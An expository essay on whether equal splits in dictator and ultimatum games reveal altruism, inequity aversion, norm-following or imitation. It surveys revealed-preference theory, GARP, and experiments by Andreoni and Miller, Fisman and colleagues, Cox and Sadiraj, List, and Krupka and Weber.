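# Underdetermination of other-regarding preferences by observed allocation choices

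## What an equal split shows and what it leaves open

An other-regarding preference depends on what others receive, and not only on one's own payoff. Economists study such preferences mostly through allocation choices, which are choices among ways of dividing payoffs between the chooser and one or more others. Volunteers divide small sums of money with strangers in a laboratory, and researchers have recently given language models the same tasks. The choices are hard to interpret because someone who hands half of a sum to a stranger may care about the stranger's payoff, dislike inequality, want to look fair, obey a rule, or do what people usually do. When the same evidence fits several hypotheses like this, philosophers say that it underdetermines the answer.

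### Two games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money between himself and a second player, who must accept the division. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of the sum, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If everyone cared only about their own money, the dictator would keep the whole sum. The proposer would offer nothing or the smallest coin, since the responder gains by accepting any positive amount.

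In a 2011 meta-study, Christoph Engel pooled more than 20,000 observations from dictator experiments. Dictators gave away about 28 percent of the sum on average, and about 64 percent of them gave something. Zhang and Ortmann later re-examined the analysis and found it robust with one important exception, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications. Engel had reported no significant effect of letting the dictator take money from the other player as well as give it, but Zhang and Ortmann found a significant one.

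Relatively few dictators give close to the average amount. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) compares two earlier dictator experiments. In one, about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, 60 percent gave something but less than half, and 20 percent gave exactly half. In the other, the shares were roughly 40, 20 and 40 percent. Almost nobody gave more than half. A sizeable minority therefore chose the equal split, but its size differed between the experiments.

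Ultimatum offers are higher, about 40 percent on average. Fehr and Schmidt report hardly any below 20 percent or above half, and responders often reject the low ones. But an ultimatum offer is poor evidence of what the proposer wants for the other player, because even a proposer who wants only money has a reason to offer more, to avoid rejection. On Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions about how much responders dislike inequality, a wholly selfish proposer does best to offer a third. In the dictator game the recipient can't reject the offer, which rules out this explanation for giving but not the others.

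### What a choice reveals

Economists infer preferences from choices using the idea of revealed preference, which goes back to work that the American economist Paul Samuelson published in 1938. If someone chooses option A when option B was available, A is revealed preferred to B, meaning that the chooser ranks A at least as high as B. If B is also revealed preferred to a third option, C, then A is indirectly revealed preferred to C.

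The exercise was meant to produce a theory that observation could refute. Samuelson (1970), in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, recalled economists who insisted that people maximize utility. Asked what utility was, they could only answer that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximized their satisfaction, which amounts to saying that people do what they do. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the worry precisely. If a utility function may have any shape, a constant one, which ranks all options as equal, fits every possible set of choices. The theory has content only with an added restriction, usually that more is better.

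Under that restriction, a utility maximizer cannot make certain combinations of choices. Suppose a dictator has 10 units, and each unit she gives up becomes 2 for the other player. She keeps 9 and gives up 1, so she gets 9 and the other player gets 2. Later she has 20 units, and each unit she gives up becomes half a unit for the other player. She keeps 2 and gives up 18, so she gets 2 and the other player gets 9. In the first task, she chose 9 and 2 when she could have had 2 and 9 with 3.5 units left over. In the second, she chose 2 and 9 when she could have had 9 and 2 with 7 units left over. A utility that rises with both payoffs would have to rank each outcome strictly above the other, which is impossible.

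The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, excludes this pattern and every longer loop of the same kind. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller 2002), which applies the axiom to gifts of money, states roughly that if A is directly or indirectly revealed preferred to B, the chooser never picks B when A lies strictly inside the budget. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of choices from linear budgets satisfies GARP, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits all of them. If the choices violate GARP, no such function fits them. The function is easy to build. In the proof by Dziewulski and colleagues, its value at each point is the lowest value among a set of straight-line functions, one for each observed choice.

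The theorem is of limited use for studying motives because it guarantees only that some utility function fits the choices, and many others may fit as well. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, pointed out that behaviour fixes a scale of preferences but no particular utility function. Successive positions on the scale could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and the person's behaviour would fit both series equally well. Similarly, when payoffs x and y are positive, someone with utility ln x + ln y behaves exactly like someone with utility xy. The function is a ranking and has no psychological content of its own. Samuelson compared it with physics, where one can describe a ball rolling down a slope as if it were minimizing an integral without implying that the ball deliberates.

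Scholars disagree about how far Samuelson wanted to push this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) quotes his early aim of "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and reads it as a proposal to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. It adds that most economists did not follow him. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that Samuelson was not the committed behaviourist he is usually taken to be, and that by about the middle of 1938 he had already settled on ordinal utility, which ranks options as better or worse without measuring by how much. This history makes little difference to what we can infer from equal splits. A utility function fitted to someone's equal splits summarizes those splits, and the claim that anything like sympathy produced them needs separate evidence.

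### Identification and observational equivalence

Econometricians have terms for this problem. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the dictionary entry *identification*, call two structures observationally equivalent when they assign the same probabilities to almost all possible data. A model is identifiable if no two distinct structures in it are observationally equivalent. The word "identification" also has many other uses, and Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts over two dozen terms for it in econometrics.

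Simple definitions are enough for allocation choices. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they predict the same choices in every situation observed. A hypothesis is identified if it is the only one considered that is compatible with the available data. Two equivalent hypotheses can stop being equivalent when a new situation is observed in which their predictions differ, and a hypothesis can stop being identified when someone proposes another that also fits the data.

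### Dividing ten units

A dictator divides 10 units, keeping x and giving y to a recipient, so x + y = 10. The six agents below all choose x = y = 5.

The first case is an altruist, an agent whose utility rises with the other's payoff. If that utility is ln x + ln y, which equals ln(xy), the agent chooses the split with the largest product. The product is 21 at a split of 7 and 3, 24 at 6 and 4, and peaks at 25 when the split is 5 and 5. This result depends on the form of the utility function. An altruist with utility x + y/2 also gains from every unit the other receives, but keeps all ten because a unit adds 1 to its utility when kept and only 1/2 when given away.

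An agent with utility min(x, y) cares only about the smaller of the two payoffs. Andreoni and Miller use this function for people who always equalize payoffs. Any move away from a split of 5 and 5 lowers the smaller payoff, so the agent chooses that split.

The third agent is inequity averse, which means that its utility falls as the gap between the two payoffs grows. In the two-player version of Fehr and Schmidt's model,

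U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

Alpha is the cost of each unit by which one is behind, and beta the cost of each unit by which one is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α) and that β lies between 0 and 1, with 1 itself excluded. Now let the agent give y units, at most 5. It keeps 10 − y and is ahead by 10 − 2y, so

U = 10 − y − β(10 − 2y) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)y.

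For gifts up to 5, utility rises with y exactly when β is greater than 1/2, because a one-for-one gift of one unit narrows the gap by two. Beyond 5 the agent falls behind, and each further unit given lowers its utility by 1 + 2α. Any β above 1/2, whether 0.51 or 0.99, therefore yields a split of 5 and 5, whatever the value of α. With β = 0.6, keeping everything is worth 4 and the equal split is worth 5. With β = 0.4, keeping everything is worth 6, so the agent gives nothing. At exactly 1/2 the agent is indifferent among all gifts from 0 to 5.

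By the same derivation, the model predicts that dictators will almost never give an amount between nothing and half, yet many do. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data refute this prediction. They revise the model by letting the dislike of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the gap, which allows such gifts but also lets the model fit a wider range of behavior.

Another agent might care about its own money and about a 50/50 norm, a shared view that one ought to divide such sums equally. Suppose any departure from the norm lowers its utility by c. If the agent departs at all, it does best to keep everything, which gives it 10 − c. Obeying gives it 5, so it obeys when c is greater than 5. Alternatively, its utility might fall by k for every unit by which the gift misses 5, in which case it obeys when k is greater than 1. This second version is equivalent to Fehr–Schmidt utility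 with α and β both equal to k/2, because a gift one unit short of half puts the chooser two units ahead. The two formulas give the same utility for every possible division, so choices in one-for-one dictator games, at any stake, cannot distinguish this norm follower from this inequality-averse agent.

The fifth agent has an image concern, a wish to appear fair to others or to itself. Suppose it values looking fair at b units, and only a gift of at least half looks fair. It then gives 5 when b is greater than 5. The calculation is the same as the norm follower's, but the two agents differ in what would remove the loss from giving less than half.

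The last agent copies the most common answer it has seen. If that answer is an equal split, it splits equally without weighing anyone's payoff. A utility function that assigns 1 to the most common answer and 0 to all others would fit this behaviour perfectly, but it would not show where the behaviour came from.

So a single equal split identifies none of the six. It does rule out a pure money maximizer with no audience to please, a Fehr–Schmidt agent with a beta below 1/2, and an altruist who counts the other's units at a constant discount.

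### Where the agents part company

Which of the six it is matters for predicting what an agent will do next, because they produce the same choice only while the situation stays the same. The obvious thing to change is the price of giving, which is how much of their own payoff the dictator must give up to raise the recipient's by one unit. In the table, the dictator again has 10 units, and each cell shows the dictator's payoff followed by the recipient's.

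| Agent | Unit given is worth 1 (price 1) | Worth 2 (price 1/2) | Worth 1/2 (price 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes ln x + ln y | 5 and 5 | 5 and 10 | 5 and 2.5 |
| Maximizes min(x, y) | 5 and 5 | 6.67 and 6.67 | 3.33 and 3.33 |
| Fehr–Schmidt, β = 0.6 | 5 and 5 | 6.67 and 6.67 | 10 and 0 |
| Obeys a norm of giving half the units | 5 and 5 | 5 and 10 | 5 and 2.5 |

In the Fehr–Schmidt row, the chooser gives when β is greater than p/(1 + p), because raising the other's payoff by one unit at price p costs the chooser p and narrows the gap between their payoffs by 1 + p. That threshold is 1/3 at a price of 1/2 and 2/3 at a price of 2, so a chooser with a β of 0.6 gives at the first price but not at the second.

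Varying the price of giving distinguishes some pairs of agents but not others. The altruist in the top row and the norm follower in the bottom row give the same amount at every price, although the altruist weighs the other player's payoff and the norm follower only counts units. Their choices differ if the other player already holds 4 units and giving is one for one. The altruist then gives 3, so that both players end with 7, while the norm follower still gives 5, half of its ten units. The norm's content also matters, since a norm of equal earnings would have produced the second row of the table, not the first.

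Other changes keep the payoffs the same. If no one is watching, an agent who wanted to look fair to other people keeps everything, though one who wants to look fair to itself may still give. If new wording has the chooser take from the other's money rather than give from its own, a norm follower may think a different norm applies. If the copier sees a crowd keep 8 and give 2, it will do the same. An agent with a fixed preference over final payoffs should not react to any of these changes. A reaction does not rule out a preference over payoffs, however, because Andreoni and Miller allow that preference to shift with features of the game such as anonymity and framing.

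Researchers have explained the equal split in four ways. The first is that the player has a preference over payoffs, either altruism or inequity aversion. The second is that the player follows a rule or a social norm, where the norm may be a shared view of what people ought to do or just what others usually do. The third is that the player benefits from splitting equally, through reputation, self-image or, where the other player has a veto, having the offer accepted. The fourth, which is specific to language models, is that the model has learned from text in which people divide things fairly and reproduces the pattern without any concern for who gets what.

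## The view that equal splits express a preference over payoffs

On this view, a person who splits a sum equally has a ranking of the possible pairs of payoffs to herself and the other player, and the equal split is the best pair on offer. If so, the same ranking should determine her choices when the stakes or the price of giving changes, and when she plays a different game months later. In experiments, people choose fairly consistently as the price of giving varies, but attempts to predict a person's behaviour in one game from her choices in another have had more mixed results.

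### Choices at many prices

Andreoni and Miller gave 176 volunteers from economics courses a series of dictator games in which the price of giving varied. In one task, a volunteer divided 60 tokens that earned 1 point each if she kept them and 2 points each if she passed them on. Each point was worth ten cents. Most volunteers completed eight tasks, and the 34 in the last session completed eleven. The price of giving ranged from 1/4 to 4. The experimenters then picked one task at random for each person and paid it out, with another volunteer as the recipient.

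Eighteen of the 176 subjects made choices that violate GARP. For 14 of the 18, an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the violations. To measure the rest, Andreoni and Miller used Afriat's index, which shows how far the budgets have to shrink before the contradictions disappear. An index of 1 means no shrinking, and 0.95 means shrinking by 5 percent. Only three people scored below 0.95, the lowest at 0.83. For each of the other 173, some well-behaved utility function fits their choices exactly or very nearly.

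A low count of violations proves little if the budgets make violations unlikely. If the budget lines never crossed, for instance, no choices on them could violate GARP. Andreoni and Miller therefore simulated 50,000 people who picked a point on each line at random. On the eight budgets 78 percent of these random choosers violated the axiom, and on the eleven budgets 95 percent did. Among the real volunteers, about 9 and 15 percent did. A second simulation built each artificial person by taking the choice on each budget from a randomly picked volunteer, and between 76 and 86 percent of these people violated GARP. Mixing choices across people removed most of the consistency, so the consistency depends on something stable within each person, which is good evidence for a preference of some kind.

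The volunteers were consistent in very different ways. Forty (22.7 percent) kept everything at every price. Another 25 (14.2 percent) always equalized the two payoffs. With the 60 tokens above, they would hold 40 and pass 20, giving each player 40 points. Eleven (6.2 percent) maximized the total by giving every token to whoever earned more from it. When tokens earned the same for both players, any division produced the same total, and three of these eleven split evenly while six kept everything. In a standard dictator game, those three would look just like the people who care about equality.

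To describe everyone in the same terms, Andreoni and Miller used a utility with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

U = [a · x^ρ + (1 − a) · y^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where x is the person's own payoff and y the other's. The weight a measures selfishness, and ρ, which is at most 1, governs the response to price. With ρ = 1 and equal weights, the person maximizes the total. As ρ falls without limit, she comes to care only about the smaller payoff. In between, someone with a positive ρ spends more of her budget on the other player when giving is cheap, and someone with a negative ρ spends more when giving is expensive. At ρ = 0 she spends the same share at every price.

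Andreoni and Miller sorted the remaining 57 percent of volunteers by the nearest of the three exact patterns, which brought the totals to 47 percent selfish, 30 percent equalizing and 22 percent total-maximizing. The labels are only approximate for these volunteers. The utility that best fits the nearly selfish group gives the other player's payoff a weight of 0.24, and the one that best fits the nearly equalizing group has a ρ of only −0.35. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences*, point out that giving a dollar never cost volunteers less than 25 cents, so even the exactly selfish ones might have given at a lower price.

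Eight or eleven choices are too few to estimate a separate utility for each person. *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) uses 50 choices from each of 76 Berkeley undergraduates. A computer drew each budget at random and displayed it as a line on a graph, and the student clicked on the division she wanted. Because so many of the lines crossed, the GARP test was much harder to pass. All 25,000 simulated random choosers violated GARP, with an average index of 0.60. Only eight students had no violations, and all eight always kept everything. But 54 of the 76 students had an index above 0.90, compared with only 12 of the 25,000 random choosers.

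In the same simulations, a random chooser facing only eight budgets scores 0.91 on average, so the earlier scores above 0.95 are less impressive than they sound. The Berkeley data provide much better evidence for the more modest claim that most people come close to maximizing some utility function over the two payoffs, while a sizeable minority do not come very close.

Fisman and colleagues then fitted a CES utility function to the choices of each of 45 students, leaving out the most erratic and those who nearly always kept everything. Twenty-two had a clearly positive ρ, so they leaned towards raising the total payoff. Fourteen had a moderately negative ρ and leaned towards reducing the gap between payoffs. Only two were near-perfect equalizers, and two were near-perfect maximizers of the total.

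### Why simple altruism is not enough

Even if people rank pairs of payoffs, economists still have to say what the ranking looks like. Rejections of positive offers in the ultimatum game rule out altruism, the simplest candidate, because accepting gives both players more than the nothing they get from a rejection. Spite, a utility that falls as the other player's payoff rises, would explain rejections but not gifts in the dictator game. Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, treat it as the central puzzle of the field that the same people pay to help others in some games and to hurt them in others.

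The Fehr–Schmidt model solves the puzzle by making the attitude depend on who is ahead. Let the sum be 1 and let the responder receive an offer s below one half. If she accepts, she is behind by 1 − 2s, and her utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If she rejects, her utility is 0. She therefore accepts when s(1 + 2α) is at least α, which means

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

A responder with an α of 0.5 rejects anything below a quarter of the sum, and one with an α of 1 rejects anything below a third. The threshold stays below one half however large α is, so nobody in the model rejects an equal split. When the same person is ahead, her choice depends on β instead, and she may give money away.

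The model also explains why fair-minded people sometimes look selfish. Fehr and Charness give the example of two responders who compete for an offer of 3 percent. If only one accepts, she gets the 3 percent and the proposer keeps 97. A responder who expects her rival to accept cannot prevent the unequal outcome, so even a strong dislike of inequality gives her no reason to refuse. A single utility function can therefore account for gifts to a powerless recipient, rejections of low offers, and acceptance of terrible ones when responders compete. This is perhaps the best argument for explaining this behaviour by preferences over payoffs.

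Some people also dislike being behind when there is no proposer to punish. Andreoni and Miller gave the 34 volunteers in their last session five fixed divisions of tokens and let them choose how much each token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. A lower value cost both players money and narrowed the gap between them. Eight of the 34 chose a lower value at least once, mostly when the division favoured the other player. A CES utility function cannot represent such a choice, because its value never falls when either player's payoff rises. Most people never chose a lower value, however, and 88 percent of all choices were for the full ten cents.

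In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, a person cares about her own payoff and about her share of the total, and, payoff aside, she prefers that share to be 1/n in a group of n. She does not care how the others divide the rest. Because utility in the model is smooth, keeping slightly more than half in a two-person split barely reduces her utility from fairness but still brings in money. Anyone who values extra money at an equal split will therefore keep slightly more than half, though she may choose exactly half if she can only divide whole dollars.

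Charness and Rabin's model has no dislike of inequality as such. For two players it can be written

U = (1 − λ) · x + λ · [δ · min(x, y) + (1 − δ) · (x + y)],

where λ is the weight on social welfare and δ the weight, within social welfare, on the worse-off player. In a one-for-one dictator game the total never changes. Each unit given, up to half, costs the dictator 1 − λ in utility and gains her λδ, because the recipient is the worse off of the two. She splits equally when λ(1 + δ) exceeds 1, for example with λ = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, and otherwise keeps everything. Those are the same two choices that the Fehr–Schmidt model allows, so a standard dictator game cannot distinguish the models.

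When the chooser is behind, a Fehr–Schmidt agent would pay to reduce the richer player's payoff, whereas a Charness–Rabin agent might pay to increase it. In one of Charness and Rabin's tasks, which Fehr and Charness recount, half of the students preferred 375 for themselves and 750 for the other player to 400 each. They gave up 25 and fell behind in order to add 350 to someone else's payoff. But an agent with the basic Charness–Rabin utility never rejects a positive ultimatum offer. Charness and Rabin's full model accounts for rejections by letting people withdraw their concern from someone who has misbehaved, which means that utility no longer depends on payoffs alone.

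### Direct tests between the models

In *Direct Tests of Individual Preferences for Efficiency and Equity*, Cox and Sadiraj (2010) used dictator games to test the central idea of each model without estimating parameters. In their first game, both players started with $15, including the show-up fee, and the dictator could send up to $10, which the experimenters tripled. Any gift left the dictator with less than the recipient, so an inequity-averse dictator should have sent nothing, but 19 of 30 sent something. The average gift of $3.60 left the dictator with $11.40 and the recipient with $25.80. The 11 who sent nothing may simply have wanted the money, so the game provides no evidence that anyone was inequity-averse.

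In two further games the dictator got 15 dollars whatever she chose and only decided what three other people would receive.

| Payoffs to the three others | Share of dictators choosing it | Models that predict it |
|---|---|---|
| **Second game (33 dictators)** | | |
| 5, 7, 38 | 15% | Charness–Rabin |
| 5, 11, 11 | 15% | Fehr–Schmidt, Bolton–Ockenfels |
| 5, 20, 20 | 70% | None of the three |
| **Third game (32 dictators)** | | |
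| 5, 20, 20 | 6% | None uniquely |
| 8, 17, 20 | 88% | Fehr–Schmidt |
| 9, 10, 26 | 6% | Charness–Rabin |

The Bolton–Ockenfels model predicts indifference among the options in the third game, since the dictator's share of the total is the same in all of them. The Charness–Rabin model does badly in both games, although the choices it predicts would have cost the dictators nothing. Cox and Sadiraj favour egocentric altruism, a CES-like utility that rises with everyone's payoff but under which a person prefers having the larger payoff to giving it to someone else. It is compatible with every choice in the first game and with 85 and 88 percent of choices in the other two. The result in the first game is weak evidence for the model, because it allows any gift there, including none. Each dictator made only one choice, so the experiment did not test whether the model fits several choices by the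 same person.

Schild (2019), in *Inequality Aversion vs Altruism*, argues that such menus reveal only a person's dominant motive, since someone who picks the option with the largest total may also dislike inequality, but less strongly. In Schild's own game, a dictator divides a fixed amount, for example 10 units, between two recipients and earns a bonus that shrinks as the division becomes more equal. She gets 1 unit for a division of 10 and 0, and nothing for 5 and 5. Because the recipients' total is fixed, concern for that total cannot explain why a dictator would give up part of the bonus. Another version fixes the gap between the recipients and lets the dictator pay only to reduce her own lead over them.

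More than half of the 69 participants showed both altruism and inequity aversion. The inequity they disliked was mostly between the two recipients, whereas the Fehr–Schmidt model includes only gaps between the chooser and others. Whether this dislike is distinct from altruism depends partly on definitions. Schild defines altruism as concern for the recipients' total. But an altruist who thinks a unit matters more to someone with little would also pay to even out the recipients' payoffs, and Schild notes that Cox and Sadiraj's utility function has this feature. The choices show that people pay for equality between strangers, but not which of these descriptions is right. The order of the tasks also influenced participants' choices, which would not happen if they had a fixed ranking of payoffs.

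The measured share of people who dislike inequality also depends on who takes part. Fehr and Charness collect results from a test in which people repeatedly choose between an equal pair of payoffs and various unequal ones. The test classified 7 to 12 percent of people in student samples as inequity averse, compared with 23 to 68 percent in samples of the general population. In another study they cite, most economics and business students preferred a larger total to equality, while most other people preferred equality. Andreoni and Miller recruited from economics courses and Fisman and colleagues from a university campus, so both studies probably understate how many people dislike inequality.

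### From one game to another

The obvious way to test a preference is to measure it in one game and use it to predict the same person's choices in another. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had each participant play four games and analysed the choices of 61 participants. They calculated α from the lowest ultimatum offer a person would accept. To calculate β, they asked whether she preferred £20 for herself and nothing for the other player, or equal amounts for both, such as £12 each, and they varied the equal amount. The first option is worth 20 − 20β to her, so if she is indifferent between it and £12 each, her β is 0.4.

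The model predicted the group totals well but often failed to predict which people would make each choice. It implies that everyone with a β above 0.5 should offer half in the ultimatum game. There were 33 such people, and 29 participants offered half, but these 29 included only 18 of the 33, along with 11 of the 26 people with a β below 0.5. In a public-good game, in which players could pay into a pot that benefited both, the model predicted that 20 people would contribute nothing. In total, 17 people contributed nothing, but 13 of the 20 paid in.

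The measured β did better in a prisoner's dilemma where one player sees the other's choice before moving. If the first player cooperates, the second gets £14 by cooperating too, or £17 by defecting, which leaves the first player with £7. Defecting is worth 17 − 10β to the second player, so the model predicts that she will cooperate if her β is above 0.3. Of the 20 people below that threshold, 16 defected, compared with 22 of the 41 above it. β therefore helped predict which individuals would defect, but 38 people defected in total when the model predicted 20.

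Participants' choices were not random, since about a third of them cooperated either in all of the ultimatum offer, the public-good game and both roles of the prisoner's dilemma, or in none of them. Blanco and colleagues suggest that these people may have had in mind a norm like tit-for-tat, which some followed and others broke. They think the Fehr–Schmidt model works at the group level because it can represent different motives in different games, but the strengths of those motives are only weakly related within a person.

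A larger study reached a more favourable result. *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time* (Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2019) measured the preferences of a broad sample of Danes and compared them with the same people's choices in a trust game and a public-good game, in experiments spread over more than a year. People who were willing to help when they were ahead were more likely to reward another player's trust and contributed more to the public good. The measured preferences predicted behaviour better than any of 21 other variables, including personality and cognitive ability. The experimenters also asked people what they expected others to contribute in the public-good game, which Blanco and colleagues had not done. The earlier study's disappointing result may therefore be partly due to mistaken assumptions about what participants expected.

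The Danish findings show that giving in a standard dictator game did not correlate well with behaviour in the other games, while results from the longer test did. A single division of a fixed sum, such as an equal split, therefore seems to be a poor measure even of the preference it supposedly reveals.

Hedegaard and colleagues describe the wider literature as unsettled. They count *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2019) among the favourable studies. It sorted students into strong altruists, moderate altruists and people who dislike being behind, and the fitted parameters helped predict choices in a trust game and in a game of rewards and punishments. Fehr and Charness report that when Bruhin and colleagues repeated the measurement three months later, the two sets of parameters had correlations of 0.48 and 0.56.

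Other long-run figures are similar. In a Swiss sample measured three years apart, 68 percent of people stayed in the same category (altruistic, inequity averse or selfish). In a German panel with four categories, 60 percent did so after two years. However, about two thirds of the panel counted as inequity averse each time, so roughly 47 percent would have matched even if people's categories in the two years were unrelated. Measured preferences are somewhat stable but also quite noisy.

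Measured inequity aversion also varies with the type of game. A meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, reported by Fehr and Charness, pooled 297 estimates from 41 articles. The average α was about 0.27 in dictator experiments and 0.73 in games where the other player could also act. The average β in dictator experiments was 0.39, and someone with that β would keep everything in a one-for-one dictator game. A model of equal splits therefore has to describe individuals rather than the average person.

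Whether such differences between games count as instability depends on the motive a theory assumes. Suppose a responder rejects a low offer when the proposer chose it but accepts the same offer when a random device chose it. If we assume she is averse to inequity, her preference looks unstable, because the payoffs are identical, but it is stable if she wants to punish unkindness.

### What a consistent ranking leaves open

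The main objection to this research is that consistent choices show that a person has a ranking, but not why she has it. One student in Fisman and colleagues' experiment had an estimated ρ of −0.01 and a weight of 0.51 on her own payoff, which means that she spent about half of every budget on the other player, whatever the price. The altruist with utility ln x + ln y and the follower of a half-the-units norm would both do this, and so would someone who just liked clicking near the middle of each line. All three pass GARP, which separates orderly choices from random ones, because following a rule also produces orderly choices.

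Defenders can reply that preferences are meant to predict new choices and should be judged by how well they do so. Andreoni and Miller's fitted utilities closely predicted the average gifts in several other dictator experiments. For a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, the utilities implied cooperation rates of between 6 and 22 percent, and the actual rate was 20 percent.

This is a fair standard, and payoff models often meet it within a family of similar games. They do worse when the situation changes but the payoffs don't. Andreoni and Miller left two prominent dictator experiments out of their comparison because extra anonymity seemed to have altered the setting. People in those experiments gave only 9 and 15 percent. Cox and Sadiraj cite an experiment by the economist John List in which dictators could take money from the other player as well as give it. The typical dictator went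 from giving to taking. Yet someone with a well-behaved ranking of payoffs who prefers giving a little to keeping everything should still prefer it when taking is also possible.

Letting the ranking shift with the setting, as Andreoni and Miller allow, would accommodate these results. But predicting behaviour in a new setting would then require knowing which features shift the ranking and by how much, which is close to asking why people give. Similarly, Fehr and Charness note that the CES and Charness–Rabin utilities fit much the same behaviour, but think the second gives a deeper understanding because it specifies the motives of increasing the total and helping whoever is worst off. Their survey concludes that most people have some kind of social preference, but leaves open how such preferences relate to social norms.

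## The view that equal splits follow a social norm or a rule

Someone may tip at a coffee shop but not at a fast-food restaurant, and in the United States but not in Europe, because she tips where people are supposed to tip. It would be odd to infer that she cares more about baristas than about other workers, or more about Americans than about Europeans. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, suggest that giving in dictator games varies for the same reason. On this view, a dictator who splits equally is doing what she thinks the situation calls for, and may have no particular concern for the recipient's payoff. The norm is a shared view of what one ought to do.

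Norms apply to actions, so this view, unlike a fixed ranking of payoffs, allows two actions with the same result to differ in how acceptable they are. The best evidence for it comes from experiments in which giving changes although the payoffs do not.

### When dictators can also take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, varied what nearly 200 dictators were allowed to do. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) review the results in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*. In the control version, the dictator had $10, the recipient had $5, and the dictator could give up to $5. About 70 percent gave something, and many gave $2.50, which left both players with $7.50. In another version, the dictator could also take $1 from the recipient. The peak at $2.50 disappeared, and giving nothing became the most common choice. Capraro and colleagues put the share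 who took the dollar at 20 percent, whereas Krupka and Weber describe taking as more common than giving nothing. In 2008, Nicholas Bardsley reported a similar fall in giving.

A fixed ranking of payoffs cannot easily explain this result, because people may switch to a new option when it is added, but its addition should not make an old option more popular.

Dictators who switch from giving $2.50 to taking $1 are also a problem, at least for the concave utility functions that Afriat's theorem provides. The division ($10, $5) lies on the straight line between ($7.50, $7.50) and ($11, $4), and a concave function cannot rank a point on that line below both ends. Someone who strictly prefers ($7.50, $7.50) to ($10, $5) therefore cannot like ($11, $4) best.

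### Measuring what people consider appropriate

A theorist could explain any such result by saying afterwards that the norm must have changed. Krupka and Weber avoided this by measuring the norm separately, with people who never played the game. They had 199 participants each read about one of two dictator games. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and the other player with nothing. In the "bully" game, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both games allow the same eleven final divisions.

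Participants rated each of the dictator's possible actions on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earned a bonus of $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in their session. The bonus makes the task a coordination game, in which participants do best by predicting the others' answers, whatever their own opinions. A shared view of proper behaviour is the obvious thing to coordinate on. Krupka and Weber scored the four answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and defined the appropriateness of an action a, N(a), as its average score.

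| Final payoffs (dictator, recipient) | N in the standard game | N in the bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The equal split has the highest rating in both games, but the selfish divisions have lower ratings when the dictator has to take money to reach them. To turn ratings into predictions, Krupka and Weber used the utility function

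u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a),

where π(a) is the dictator's own payoff from the action, V is the value she places on that money, and γ is the weight she gives to appropriateness. Someone with a γ of zero always keeps as much as possible.

A second experiment, with 106 dictators who had not seen the rating task, provided estimates of the weights. If V is proportional to money, the average dictator would give up $5.66 to take an action rated 1 instead of one rated −1, so each point of appropriateness is worth $2.83 to her. In the standard game, keeping everything is then worth 10 − 0.80 × 2.83, or $7.74, and the equal split is worth 5 + 0.87 × 2.83, or $7.46, so she would keep everything if she chose without error. In the bully game, the same calculation gives $7.45 for taking everything and $7.63 for leaving the split equal, so she would leave it equal. Her weights and the payoffs are the same in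 both games, so her choice changes only because of small differences in the ratings.

Dictators' actual choices shifted in this direction. Excluding the few who gave more than half, 17 percent of dictators split equally in the standard game and 37 percent did so in the bully game. The share of all dictators who left the other player with between $1 and $4 fell from 46 to 28 percent.

The method also explains the taking experiment. Raters gave keeping everything an average of −0.75 in List's control version, but −0.26 when the dictator could have taken a dollar, so keeping the money looked better when a worse option was available. Krupka and Weber used the weights from their own experiment to predict how behaviour would change in List's. They got the direction right but predicted too much fair behaviour. A separate estimate from List's data put the value of moving from a rating of −1 to 1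 at $2.67, less than half the earlier figure. List's dictators had $5 to divide instead of $10, so the weights may depend on the stakes.

Adding an option to take seems to change behaviour more reliably than changing only the starting point, which may have no effect if the final payoffs stay the same. Capraro and colleagues cite four experiments that did not find more generosity when dictators had to take instead of give.

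### Obeying a rule that helps nobody

Average ratings cannot show which people care about norms. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) measured how much each person cares about following rules, using a task that involves no sharing. A participant moves a stick figure across a screen past five red traffic lights. She starts with €8 and loses €0.08 per second. Each light turns green after five seconds, but she can walk on at any time. The instructions state that "the rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green". Waiting at all five lights costs her €2 and benefits nobody, so altruists and inequity-averse people should ignore the rule, as selfish people should.

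Of the participants who read this rule, 62.5 percent obeyed it at every light. When Kimbrough and Vostroknutov removed the word "rule" and only explained how the lights worked, 12.5 percent waited as long as the rule had required. Habits from real traffic lights therefore explain only a small part of the obedience.

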